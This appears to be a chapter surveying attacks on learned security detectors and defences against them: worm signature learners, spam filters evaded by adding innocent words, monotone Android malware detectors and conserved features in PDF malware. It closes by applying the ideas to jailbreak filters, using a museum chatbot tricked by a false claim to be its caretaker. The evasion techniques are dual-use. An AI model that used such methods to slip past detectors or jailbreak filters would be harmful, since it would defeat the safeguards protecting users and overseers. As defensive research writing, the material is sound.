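Li and colleagues also attacked the grouping step by having each worm copy 40 tokens from the harmless flows in the same pool. With 50 samples and 50% noise, Polygraph's signature missed every worm while Hamsa's was correct, but the researchers ran only two trials. *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, by Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, points out that both systems rely on an assumption that not all software flaws satisfy.

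### Decoys in the training samples

An attacker can mislead these learners even when every sample is labelled correctly. Suppose the museum's filter learns to require every phrase that all its saved trick messages share. If the first few tricksters all mention dinosaurs, the filter will require a mention of dinosaurs as well as the trick itself, so the next trickster can get through by not mentioning them.

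Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), showed that a worm can mislead Polygraph, their own signature-learning system. In one version of the attack, the worm starts with many decoy strings that it doesn't need, and the conjunction learner produces a signature that requires all of them. Whenever the defender releases a new signature, the worm drops one more decoy to evade it. Each new sample exposes only one decoy as unnecessary, so with 400 decoys the signature misses every new worm until the learner has about 400 samples.

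A simpler version doesn't require the attacker to follow the defender's updates. Each copy of the worm contains each of D decoys with probability p. After s samples, about D × p^s decoys have appeared in every sample by chance, and the learner requires all of them. A new copy contains them all with probability p raised to that number, so the expected share of worms missed is

1 − p^(D × p^s).

With D = 400, p = 0.995 and s = 100, about 242 decoys end up in the signature, which then misses about 70% of new worms. Even after 500 samples, it would miss about 15%. Newsome and colleagues tested the attack by adding 400 two-byte decoys to a real exploit and generating 1,000 new worms for each measurement, and the results matched the formula. Grouping the samples first doesn't help, because smaller groups share more decoys, which makes their signatures even more specific.

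The researchers modelled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while a defender monitored 1,000 internet addresses. At first, the worm infects about 1,000 computers for each sample that the defender collects. They assumed that five samples would be enough to stop a worm without decoys, which by then would have infected 4,990 computers, or about 0.5%. When the worm used 400 decoys and dropped them one by one, the infected share rose to 33.0%, and with the random version it reached 30.5%. The model favours the defender by assuming that each new signature reaches every computer instantly.

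Hamsa resisted the random decoys much better, missing about 5% of new worms in the case where Polygraph missed 70%. It stops adding tokens once the signature matches few enough harmless flows, so the signature includes fewer decoys. But its guarantee covers only the worms in the suspicious pool, and later worms may not resemble them. An attacker who can add noise to that pool can influence which decoys Hamsa chooses, then leave those decoys out of later worms.

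Weighted signatures resist both versions because Polygraph sets the threshold using harmless traffic, so unused decoys can't raise it. However, decoys that do occur in harmless traffic can make the signatures fail. Suppose a small share of normal requests contain ten particular strings, and each worm includes three of them. The learner gives all ten a high score, so the normal requests that contain all ten can outscore the worms. It must then either block those requests or miss the worms, and further samples don't help. Newsome and colleagues calculated that this attack could work for a wide range of token frequencies.

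They proposed running the vulnerable server and observing which bytes trigger the flaw. This separates the strings a worm needs from the others it contains, but someone has to run the server. They argued that if learners have to rely on the bytes alone, researchers should look for algorithms with a proven limit on mistakes, and they suggested Winnow.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, studied how well any such learner could do. In their model, a flow is a worm exactly when it contains all n strings of a true signature. Each of these strings is grouped with r − 1 look-alikes, and the learner initially has no reason to prefer any of the r candidates over the others. The size of a group depends on what the learner measures. A learner that checks only how rare each string is in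 normal traffic faces more look-alikes than one that also checks how rare each pair of strings is.

The learner classifies one flow at a time, then sees the correct label and updates its signature. Even though the labels are always right and the learner can use any kind of signature, an attacker can force any deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) to make at least n log r mistakes.

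The argument uses repeated halving. The attacker presents a flow that contains every candidate from all the groups except one, and half of the candidates from that group. The true string for that group is in the included half if the flow is a worm, and in the other half if it is harmless. Because the learner's answers are predictable, there is always some true signature for which its answer is wrong. Each mistake halves the remaining candidates in that group, so the attacker can force log₂ r mistakes when r is a power of two, and then start on the next group. With n = 10 and r = 100, the formula gives about 66 mistakes. For learners that make random choices, the guaranteed number of mistakes is half as large on average.

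### Winnow

Winnow, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, comes fairly close to this limit. Applied to worms, it gives each of the n × r candidate strings a weight of 1. For each flow, it adds up the weights of the strings that are missing. If the total is at least nr/2, it classifies the flow as harmless, and otherwise as a worm. It changes the weights only after a mistake:

- If it missed a worm, none of the missing strings can belong to the true signature, so it sets their weights to zero.
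- If it flagged a harmless flow, at least one of the missing strings must belong to the true signature, so it doubles all their weights.

Each false alarm doubles the weight of at least one true string. A true string's weight can double at most log₂(nr) times, because after that its absence alone is enough to classify a flow as harmless. There are n true strings, so there can be at most n log₂(nr) false alarms.

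The total weight starts at nr. Each miss removes at least nr/2, and each false alarm adds less than nr/2, so there can be at most two more misses than false alarms. Winnow therefore makes at most 2n log₂(nr) + 2 mistakes, or about 201 in the example with 1,000 candidates. Venkataraman and colleagues give the same bound, n(log r + log n), apart from constant factors.

### Ruling out one kind of error

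Many operators prefer a learner that never blocks harmless traffic. An attacker can make this learner miss at least n(r − 1) worms, or 990 in the example, compared with 66 mistakes in the general case. To avoid blocking harmless traffic, the learner has to require every string that might still belong to the true signature. The attacker sends worms that each leave out one look-alike, and the learner misses each worm but can rule out only that look-alike. The worm that drops one decoy at a time beats Polygraph's conjunctions in this way.

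A learner that must never miss a worm does far worse. It has to flag every flow that matches any signature still possible, and at first there are r^n possible signatures. The attacker can send harmless flows that each contain just one candidate from each group, so that each false alarm rules out only one signature. The bound is r^n − 1 false alarms, or about 10^20 in the example. The number is so much larger because a harmless flow is less informative than a worm. A string missing from a worm can't be in the true signature, but a harmless flow shows only that the true signature includes at least one of the strings missing from it.

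Allowing a few of the errors the defender most wants to avoid reduces these numbers but leaves them large. In the example, an attacker can still force 495 missed worms when fewer than five false alarms are allowed, and 9,999 false alarms when fewer than four misses are allowed.

### When the bounds weaken

The general bound assumes that the learner must classify every possible flow correctly, including harmless ones that would never occur in practice. Venkataraman and colleagues also considered a learner that has to be right only about worms and the harmless flows that regularly appear in normal traffic. The bound then depends on the overlap d, the largest share of the true signature's strings that appear together in normal traffic. For deterministic learners that use weighted scores, it becomes

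log r / log(1/d).

For r = 100, the bound is about 44 mistakes if normal flows can contain nine of the ten true strings, and about 7 if they never contain more than five. When worms and normal traffic differ by only one string, the learner has to identify that string exactly. With a larger gap, it can be wrong about some strings and still put every worm above the threshold and every normal flow below it.

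This helps only with some worms. In Polygraph's web worm, all but one of the tokens were common in normal requests, so its overlap was probably close to the worst case. A lower bound also doesn't show that any learner does that well. It leaves open whether learning from byte patterns works when the overlap is small and the labels are accurate.

A learner such as Winnow eventually stops making mistakes because each mistake gives it information about the true signature, but that information is useful only while the signature stays the same. The server flaw that a worm exploits keeps the worm's signature fixed. If the attacker switches to a different flaw, the learner has to start again, and if the attacker can keep switching, the learner may never converge. A filter that learns from observed jailbreaks has the same problem unless new jailbreaks have to share a fixed set of features with the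 old ones.

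## Spam filters and malware detectors when attackers add innocent content

A worm has to keep the bytes that trigger a software flaw, but its author can add almost anything around them. Spammers can also add text freely, which is enough to evade many spam filters because those filters treat some words as evidence that a message is legitimate.

A simple statistical spam filter scores words the way Polygraph's weighted signatures score byte strings. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of spam that contains it to the share of legitimate mail that does, so words more common in legitimate mail get negative weights. The filter blocks a message if the sum of its words' weights exceeds a threshold.

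Suppose a museum's mail filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks any message that scores above 4. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. A spam message contains "prize", which occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and "cheap" and "click", which each occur in 10% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. The three weights are 3.0, 1.6 and 1.6, so the message scores 6.2 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "exhibition" and "curator", which each occur in 1% of spam and 5% of the museum's legitimate mail. Each has a weight of −1.6, so the score falls to 3.0 and the filter lets the message through with the advertisement unchanged.

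### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many added words would get a typical blocked message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, much like the simple filter above, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels. Both used a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

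Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Adding common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam past a filter, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. Spammers needed far fewer words if they chose ones that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. With the best list for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Those attackers had no access to the filter, but if they could send it test messages and see which ones it blocked, 30 words would be enough against either filter.

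The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but it had more extreme weights. The word with the most negative weight supplied 63% of the reduction needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for the equivalent word in the naive Bayes filter. Lowering the false positive rate to 5% made both filters easier to beat, because with a higher threshold the scores of blocked messages don't have to fall as far.

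### A filter that anticipates the disguise

A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had treated spam filtering as a game. The spammer pays a cost for each change to a message and earns a fixed reward if it gets through. If a message scores G above the threshold, the spammer looks for the set of changes that minimises

total cost, subject to total reduction in score ≥ G,

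and makes those changes only if they cost less than the reward. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general but quick to solve if the scores are rounded. When every added word costs the same, the spammer simply starts with the most negative words.

The filter then makes its move. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

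P(message | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(original | spam),

where the sum runs over every original whose best disguise is the message in question, including the message itself if the spammer would have left it alone. The filter compares this with the probability of seeing the message in legitimate mail. In the museum example, a message that scores 3.0 and contains "exhibition" and "curator" is suspicious because removing either word would put it back above the threshold, as one would expect if a spammer had added just enough words.

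Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. Before the attack, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages. When a spammer who knew the filter's weights could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for this attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two.

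The recovery is so complete because the filter was built with an exact model of how the spammer would behave. In the museum example, a spammer could add a third word with a weight of −1.6, which would bring the score down to 1.4. Removing any one of the three words would then leave the message below the threshold, so it wouldn't be the minimal disguise of any spam message. The filter would use the ordinary score and let it through. A spammer who didn't bother with a disguise could also get through, because the filter is built on the assumption that spammers disguise every message worth disguising, and so it treats an undisguised one as legitimate. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this also helps some legitimate messages that look like spam, which are no longer blocked.

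They also let the game continue for many rounds. To keep the calculation manageable, the spammer approximated each new filter with a naive Bayes model trained on its decisions. The game never reached a stable outcome. Once spammers had used certain innocent words, those words became common in spam and no longer made a message look innocent. The spammers switched to other words, the first group became innocent again, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests suggested that frequent retraining helped, especially when the newest messages counted more. However, retraining can make a list of innocent words ineffective only after spammers have used it.

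### Selecting features that are hard to evade

Using fewer features can make a spam filter easier to evade, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. Suppose a spam message contains six suspicious words with a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 2.5. The spammer has to remove four of them to get below the threshold. If the six words usually occur together, three are enough to recognise ordinary spam, so a selection algorithm may keep only three, and training may give each a weight of 2. The message still scores 6, but the spammer now has to remove only two words.

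Zhang and colleagues, in their work on adversarial feature selection, respond by including the attacker in the choice of features. Among all sets θ of m features, they look for the one with the highest value of

G(θ) + λS(θ).

G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack. S is the smallest number of changes that would get a malicious example past the classifier, averaged over the malicious examples. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up to make evasion harder.

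Checking every set would take far too long, so the search is greedy:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature to the current set in turn, train a classifier on the result, and estimate G on examples held out from training.
3. Attack each of these classifiers and record S, divided by the largest S among the candidates so that its scale doesn't depend on the number of features.
4. Keep the feature with the highest combined score, and repeat until the set has m features.

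The search can also run backwards, starting with every feature and removing one at a time. Either way, each candidate set needs its own simulated attack. For a linear filter, the attack changes the words with the largest weights. For a curved decision boundary, the method moves each malicious example step by step in the direction that lowers its score fastest, then tries to bring it back as close as possible to where it started. This may miss the smallest change that evades the classifier, in which case S overstates how hard evasion is. Choosing 100 features out of 500 means comparing about 45,000 candidate sets, but the defender does this only when choosing features, not when filtering mail.

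For the spam experiment, the researchers cut a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words to 500 by ordinary feature selection, then compared the two ways of reducing it further. They repeated the comparison five times, with 2,500 messages for training and 2,500 for testing. The attacker could add or remove up to 20 words per message, and the threshold allowed 1% false positives. They set λ to 0.5, the largest of three values that lowered detection by no more than one percentage point when there was no attack.

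With 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, the two methods did about equally well without an attack, and the adversarial method detected significantly more spam under attack. But it only slowed the attacker down. Even an attacker who knew which words the filter used but had to estimate their weights from 500 messages could get past it almost every time with 20 changes.

This experiment also weakens the case for spreading weight evenly across features, as some of the methods for handling missing features do. Across 200 linear classifiers, evenness had almost no correlation with the average number of changes needed to evade detection, so measuring it is a poor substitute for simulating attacks. One likely reason is that evenness is calculated from the weights alone, without considering which features occur in the attacks.

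The second experiment used 5,993 malicious and 5,591 harmless PDF files. The features were the counts of 114 keywords that describe the objects in a file. Removing an object can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. Each of ten runs used 500 files for training and 500 for testing, and the researchers tested selections of 23, 46, 68 and 91 keywords. The adversarial method again did better on average, but results varied more between runs. Against an attacker with full knowledge, few of the differences were statistically significant. Against one who had to approximate the classifier, the advantage was significant for the three smaller sets, except when the attacker added only a few keywords.

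The method had mostly picked keywords that were more frequent in malicious files than in harmless ones. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for such features directly, without simulating attacks.

### Swapping one feature for another

Counting changes to the selected features can still be a misleading measure of security, because attackers can also use the features that the defender dropped. Suppose the word "bargain" occurs in 3% of spam and 0.6% of legitimate mail. It has the same weight as "cheap", 1.6, but occurs less often, so a selection algorithm might keep "cheap" and drop "bargain". Before the selection, replacing "cheap" with "bargain" in the museum's spam message would have left its score at 6.2. Afterwards, the same replacement lowers the score to 4.6, and a similar replacement for "click" gets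 the message through with its offer unchanged.

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik (2014) studied attackers who substitute one feature for another. They found that feature reduction had severe weaknesses under several assumptions about the attacker's goals, especially when the attacker could replace words with synonyms or change letters within words. Their main remedy chooses the features and trains the classifier in one optimisation problem that penalises large feature sets and models how attackers will respond. They report that it clearly outperformed existing methods.

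A simpler precaution is to merge words that an attacker can use interchangeably into one feature, so that "cheap" and "bargain" count the same. The defender must know the replacements in advance, which is easier for dictionary synonyms than for invented spellings. Even when a filter anticipates synonyms, some spam gets through. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a standard database, the ordinary filter missed 408 of the 481 spam messages. The filter that anticipated the replacements still missed 164, compared with 93 when the spammer could only add words. Replacing a word, unlike adding one, removes some of the original evidence.

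### Detectors whose score can never fall

Attackers who only add features have a weakness that defenders can exploit. A detector is monotone if adding a feature never lowers its score:

score(S plus any additions) ≥ score(S),

where S is the set of features in the original input. If a monotone detector flags an attack, it will also flag every version with more features. The attacker's knowledge and the number of additions make no difference. A detector that flags any input on which at least one chosen feature fires is monotone, and so is a linear filter with no negative weights.

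Setting all the negative weights in the museum's filter to zero would make it monotone. The spam message would then score 6.2 however often it mentioned curators. But innocent words would no longer lower the scores of legitimate messages either. Suppose the museum shop writes to the director about a prize draw, and the message contains "prize", "click" and three words that each had a weight of −1.6. The original filter gives this message a score of about −0.2, while the monotone one gives it 4.6 and blocks it. Raising the threshold to 5 would let it through, along with every spam message that scores between 4 and 5.

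Monotone malware detectors date from 2018. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) write in *More Is Never Less* that Incer and colleagues built one for Windows programs out of decision trees and reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%, which they regarded as the trade-off for security. In the same year, Fleshman and colleagues trained linear models and neural networks without negative weights. This completely stopped attackers from evading the linear models by adding content, and almost completely stopped them from evading the neural network that way.

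### A monotone detector for Android malware

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce that drawback. They studied detectors that read an Android app without running it and list the strings it contains, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Most such detectors check for a fixed vocabulary, often of 10,000 strings. That vocabulary covered only about 28% of the strings in a typical app, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

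Their detector, MalSets, can use any string. A general text encoder, a program that represents text as a list of numbers, first processes each string separately. A small neural network then converts each result into 200 values, called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any string in the app produces. The final score is

b + w1 × (highest value in channel 1) + … + w200 × (highest value in channel 200),

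where none of the weights w is negative and b is a constant.

If one string in a malicious app produces a value of 0.9 in a channel that indicates malware, an attacker can add a thousand harmless strings with lower values and the highest value will still be 0.9. An added string with a higher value would only raise the score. In an ordinary neural network, the first layer adds up the contributions of all the strings, so negative contributions from harmless ones can cancel the evidence of malware.

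The design needs both to keep the highest values and to use non-negative weights in the final step. When the researchers kept the highest values but allowed negative weights in the final step, their strongest attack still got 96.5% of previously detected malware past the detector. When they instead put non-negative weights only in the last layer of an ordinary network, the attack succeeded every time, because the innocent content had already cancelled out the evidence of malware in an earlier layer.

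The test used 224,965 apps from Google's store, dated 2021 to 2024. An app counted as malware if at least two antivirus products had flagged it, and about one in ten met that standard. The detectors were trained on apps from 2021 and then received labels each month for 400 new apps, mostly those with the least certain predictions. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022.

The attackers added up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps to each malicious app, choosing from a pool of 33,280. The five kinds of attacker ranged from one who knew nothing about the detector and added fragments at random to one who knew it completely and always added the fragment that lowered the score most. The experiment simulated these additions using records of which strings each fragment would add, and the additions were unusually large.

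The table compares ordinary and monotone versions of four types of detector. The F1 score combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, so if both shares are 38%, F1 is 38. The attack figures are for the attacker with full knowledge.

| Type of detector | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotone, with or without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
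| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 0.0 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 2.3 | 38.4 |

None of the five attackers got any detected app past a monotone detector. Adding fragments at random, without any knowledge of the detector, got an average of 62.3% of detected malware past the other detectors.

Making MalSets monotone lowered its F1 score by about 20%, compared with 37% for the decision trees and 65% for the neural network. Its loss was smaller partly because only its last step has to avoid negative weights, and partly because it has an open vocabulary. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one too. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware with the fixed vocabulary but only 3% when the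 detector could use every string.

The guarantee applies only to malware that the detector already catches, and with an F1 score of 38.4, MalSets misses a lot of malware or raises many false alarms even without an attack. Its advantage over the ordinary, non-monotone version also depends on how quickly the defender can respond. In another test, where the attacked apps were among those available for monthly labelling and retraining, the ordinary version recovered to an F1 score of 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept adding code until the detector was so confident that an analyst was unlikely to check the app. A defender who expects few attacks of this kind might reasonably prefer the ordinary version, which scored almost ten points higher when there was no attack.

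Monotone detectors are also vulnerable during training. An attacker who can add harmless apps with typical malware features to the training data could train the detector to ignore those features. Herzog and colleagues didn't test this attack.

### Why removal still works

A monotone detector doesn't protect against attackers who remove features. Adding a feature can't lower the score, so removing one can't raise it. In the museum example, deleting "prize" lowers the monotone filter's score from 6.2 to 3.2, and replacing it with a word the filter doesn't know has the same effect. Herzog and colleagues excluded removal and disguise from their tests, although they accept that both are feasible for Android apps.

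An open vocabulary might make substitution harder, because a text encoder can give similar strings similar values. A test that only adds strings can't measure this effect. Keeping only the highest value in each channel could make removal easier. If a single string accounts for most of the evidence in several channels, the attacker may need to remove or rename only that string.

Whether attackers can remove the features a detector looks for depends on the kind of attack. Spammers can reword nearly everything as long as the reader still understands the offer, and people who write jailbreaks have similar freedom. A malicious program stops working if its author removes a part it needs. A monotone detector is therefore most useful when it relies on conserved features, which are those the attack needs in order to work.

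## PDF malware and the features an attack cannot drop

A PDF can contain a small program, and attackers use such programs to break into the computers of people who open the file. The program has to be in the file, and something has to start it, so PDF malware is a good place to look for conserved features, which are features that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses them to make PDF malware detectors harder to evade.

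### Four detectors and an attack on real files

A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, that refer to one another. An object's structural path is the sequence of names along the shortest chain of references from the file's root to that object. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file.

The detector SL2013 checks for 6,087 structural paths, the most common ones in a collection of 658,763 PDFs. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths that mean the same thing, which leaves 961 features. Both record only whether a path is present. PDFRate instead uses properties such as the file's size, its author field and the number of times certain keywords occur. Its developers documented only 135 of its 202 features, so Tong and colleagues used a published imitation built on those 135. They tested one version of the imitation that uses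 numerical values and another that records only whether each value is zero.

They trained the detectors on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files from Contagio, a public archive, and tested them on another 5,276 malicious and 4,459 harmless ones.

The main attack, EvadeML, randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious file, taking new objects from harmless files. It makes 48 variants at a time and runs each in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records whether the file still behaves like malware. It also gets each variant's score from the detector, then alters the most promising variants again, for up to 20 rounds. The attacker needs the detector's scores but not its design. Tong and colleagues measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious test files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

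SL2013 resisted 16% of the attacks, Hidost and the numerical version of PDFRate resisted only 2% each, and the yes-or-no version of PDFRate resisted all of them. The last result surprised the researchers. One likely reason for it is that an attacker can easily change how often a keyword occurs, but has to remove every instance to change a yes to a no.

### Finding conserved features by breaking files

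Tong and colleagues found the conserved features for SL2013 with a procedure that takes malicious files apart:

1. Delete one object at a time and run the rest of the file in the sandbox. If it still behaves like malware, it didn't need that object's path.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a harmless file. If the malware still works, it didn't need that path either.
3. Combine the results for all the files. Drop a path, and any paths that depend on it, if at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it.

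This left 8 of the 6,087 paths. Four involve JavaScript, the language of most malicious scripts in PDFs, and the others include /OpenAction and /Pages. Under Hidost's merging rules, the eight paths became 7 conserved features out of 961. For the yes-or-no version of PDFRate, the researchers deleted conserved paths from the malicious files and noted which features switched from one to zero. Four of the 135 features did, two of which count JavaScript keywords. The researchers left open how to define conserved features for numerical values.

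The third step keeps a path on the list even if 10 files need it and 29 don't, so some attacks can do without a "conserved" feature. The procedure can also miss features, because it changes only one object at a time. If a file has two ways to start its script, deleting either one leaves the malware working, so the procedure marks both as unnecessary.

### Eight conserved features against eight chosen by L1

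EvadeML could not get any of the 100 test files past a classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features. Tong and colleagues also used L1 regularisation to choose eight features, but only three of those were conserved, and the resulting classifier resisted evasion poorly. The L1 selection did not include all eight conserved features until it had grown to 510 features. The L1 classifier was linear, whereas SL2013 normally uses a curved boundary, so the choice of features may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

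L1 keeps features that help to predict which training files are malicious, but some of them help only because attackers haven't bothered to change them. If malicious PDFs often have no author, a missing author is good evidence of malware until attackers start filling in a name. By contrast, malware may need /Pages, but ordinary documents need it too, so its presence hardly helps to tell them apart. Correlations in the training data show how attackers happened to write their files, but finding out what they could have written instead requires changing the files and running them.

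*DMLDroid* (2025) describes Android permissions and intents (the messages apps use to request actions) as strong indicators of malware, but ones that attackers can change without affecting the malicious behaviour.

A classifier that used only the eight conserved features was much worse at ordinary detection, missing 11% of the malware in the test set at a false positive rate of 4%. If one PDF in a hundred were malicious, only about 18% of its alarms would be real. A classifier that only checked whether the file contained any JavaScript did nearly as well, missing 14% at the same false positive rate, and it also resisted EvadeML. Tong and colleagues consider both classifiers impractical.

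### Changes on paper and changes to real files

A defender can keep all the features and instead train the detector on evasive examples. After training a first version, the defender attacks it using a chosen set of malicious examples, adds the resulting variants to the training data labelled as malicious, and trains again. The defender repeats this until the attack produces no new variants or a limit on rounds is reached. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls this kind of training one of the few defences that have consistently held up in tests.

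Running EvadeML in every round is slow because each variant has to go through the sandbox. Most research on robust classifiers uses a shortcut in which the attacker changes the feature values directly and nobody builds a file. In the version that Tong and colleagues used, the attacker starts with a malicious file's feature values m and looks for new values x that minimise

f(x) + λ Σ (x_i − m_i)²,

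where f is the detector's score and λ is the price of a change. With yes-or-no features and λ = 0.005, a change is worth making if it lowers the score by more than 0.005.

Some of these changes would not work in a real file, such as adding an object while making the file smaller, or deleting the script that does the harm. The number of changes is also a poor guide to whether the malware still works. It can keep working after an attacker adds a thousand useless objects to the file, but stop working if the attacker removes one JavaScript tag.

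Tong and colleagues' remedy was to add one constraint to the paper attack:

x_i = m_i for every conserved feature i.

The attacker may change everything else. The table shows robustness against EvadeML after each kind of training.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on paper | On paper, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
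| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
| PDFRate, yes or no | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

For the two detectors that use structural paths, attacks simulated by changing feature values were a poor substitute for real attacks until the researchers held the conserved features fixed. For PDFRate, simulated attacks worked without this constraint, but training on them made ordinary detection worse when the false positive rate had to be very low. Fixing the conserved features reduced this loss for the version with yes-or-no features. The constraint probably helps because an unconstrained attacker often removes the malicious script itself, so the detector learns to flag feature values that only harmless files would have.

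It isn't clear how much the exact list of conserved features matters. When the researchers fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, SL2013's robustness rose from 87% to 100%, but Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%.

Retraining doesn't help every detector. When Herzog and colleagues included altered Android apps in the monthly retraining, attackers with full knowledge still got all detected malware past DREBIN, a linear detector. Against DRMD, which uses neural networks, they succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 100% when the training data didn't include altered apps.

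Researchers have started to test the two kinds of attack separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors in which attacks change feature values in one track and modify working apps in the other. A detector enters the robustness test only if it flags at most 1% of harmless apps.

### Attacks the detectors had not trained on

Detectors retrained on EvadeML did well against EvadeML but often failed against other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, uses a neural network to choose which features of harmless files to add to a malicious one. Tong and colleagues found that EvadeML-trained detectors had 0% robustness to MalGAN in most cases. Detectors trained against changes to feature values alone, with the conserved features held fixed, resisted it every time. The test may favour these detectors, since MalGAN also works on feature values and the researchers didn't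 build the files, but the researchers argue that adding the corresponding objects to a real PDF would be easy.

Another attack, an enhanced form of Mimicry, modifies real files. It makes a malicious PDF resemble each of 30 harmless ones and submits the most convincing version that still works. It evaded the EvadeML-trained numerical version of PDFRate in most cases, while the detectors trained on simulated changes to feature values remained robust.

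Reverse mimicry, which inserts a malicious script into a harmless file, also defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors and got a substantial share of files past the classifiers that used only conserved features. The attack requires JavaScript, but it places the script at structural paths too rare to be among SL2013's or Hidost's features, so the detector doesn't measure it. For Hidost, the detector retrained with conserved features fixed was nearly 20% more robust than the classifier that used only conserved features.

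Tong and colleagues designed the last attack to defeat PDFRate's conserved features. The PDF standard allows a keyword's characters to be written as numeric codes, which PDF readers decode but the imitation of PDFRate didn't. The malware therefore kept everything it needed, but the detector no longer measured it. The robustness of the classifier that used only conserved features fell to 0%.

The version of PDFRate that Tong and colleagues retrained with conserved features fixed still resisted attack 98% of the time. Fixing those features doesn't explain the resistance, because both versions retrained on simulated changes to feature values without that constraint resisted every time. These detectors could still use the rest of the 135 features, and retraining had probably kept them from depending on only a few. Tong and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that conserved features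 may be only part of the solution.

### Later tests and other kinds of malware

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the classifier that Tong and colleagues had released. The classifier flagged 4.96% of the harmless files in the Contagio collection and 12.59% of those in a newer collection, where it still caught 97.3% of the malware. Liu and colleagues think that harmless PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones. Conserved features don't protect against changes in harmless files, because they limit only what attackers can change. The classifier caught 94% and 71% of malicious examples under two attacks on its feature values, and a little over half under reverse mimicry.

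Their own detector also uses the references between objects, and a language model describes each object. The best version caught every reverse mimicry file and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the harmless Contagio files. When they discarded the references and averaged the descriptions, it caught none of the reverse mimicry files. The way a script connects to the rest of the file therefore seems much harder to disguise than which objects are present. But the language model's training text included the newer collection, without labels. With a language model trained only on the Contagio files, the detector caught 42% of the reverse mimicry files.

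Conserved features may be scarcer in other file types. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) consider it futile to rely only on hard-to-change features of Windows programs, because attackers can alter almost all features by adding useless content. They recommend combining a monotone detector with features that an attacker can increase but not decrease. For example, an attacker can easily add readable text to a program but may be unable to remove the text already there. The number of text strings is then a safe feature, but the proportion of letters that are "e" isn't, because added text can lower it.

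They also hand-picked 40 features that are difficult to reduce without the program's source code, such as the number of functions it imports. Someone who rents malware from its author may not have the source code, but the author does, so whether a feature is conserved depends on who the attacker is as well as on what the attack needs.

Attackers can also replace one function with an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. Gimenez and colleagues designed a detector that learns from example attacks how to combine these counts, so a swap doesn't change the total. This guarantee covers only the kinds of change in the examples. Herzog and colleagues say that removing malicious features from Android malware without breaking it is an open problem.

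### What a jailbreak could not drop

Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features might also exist elsewhere, such as a link or an attachment in spam, or the commands that an attack on a database needs. They don't discuss jailbreaks, so applying the idea to language models is speculative.

A PDF reader runs a script only if the file identifies it in one of a few ways. A language model can interpret the same request in many wordings and languages, so probably no single word is conserved. But the attacker still has to convey what the model should produce. If jailbreaks have a conserved feature, it is more likely to be the meaning of the request, as the model interprets it, than anything in its wording.

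A defender could adapt the deletion procedure by removing parts of a jailbreak and checking whether the model still gives the harmful answer. For example, the museum could test the message from the man who told its chatbot that he was the new caretaker and had to dust the treasure. If the chatbot refuses both when the museum deletes his claim to a job and when it replaces the claim with a remark about the weather, the claim looks conserved. But the girl who asked for a rhyme about the other rooms never made such a claim. Pooling many messages wouldn't reveal that some attacks don't need the claim, because the procedure tests a feature only in messages that contain it. The same limitation applied to PDFs, where JavaScript features were conserved although 14% of the malicious test files contained no JavaScript.

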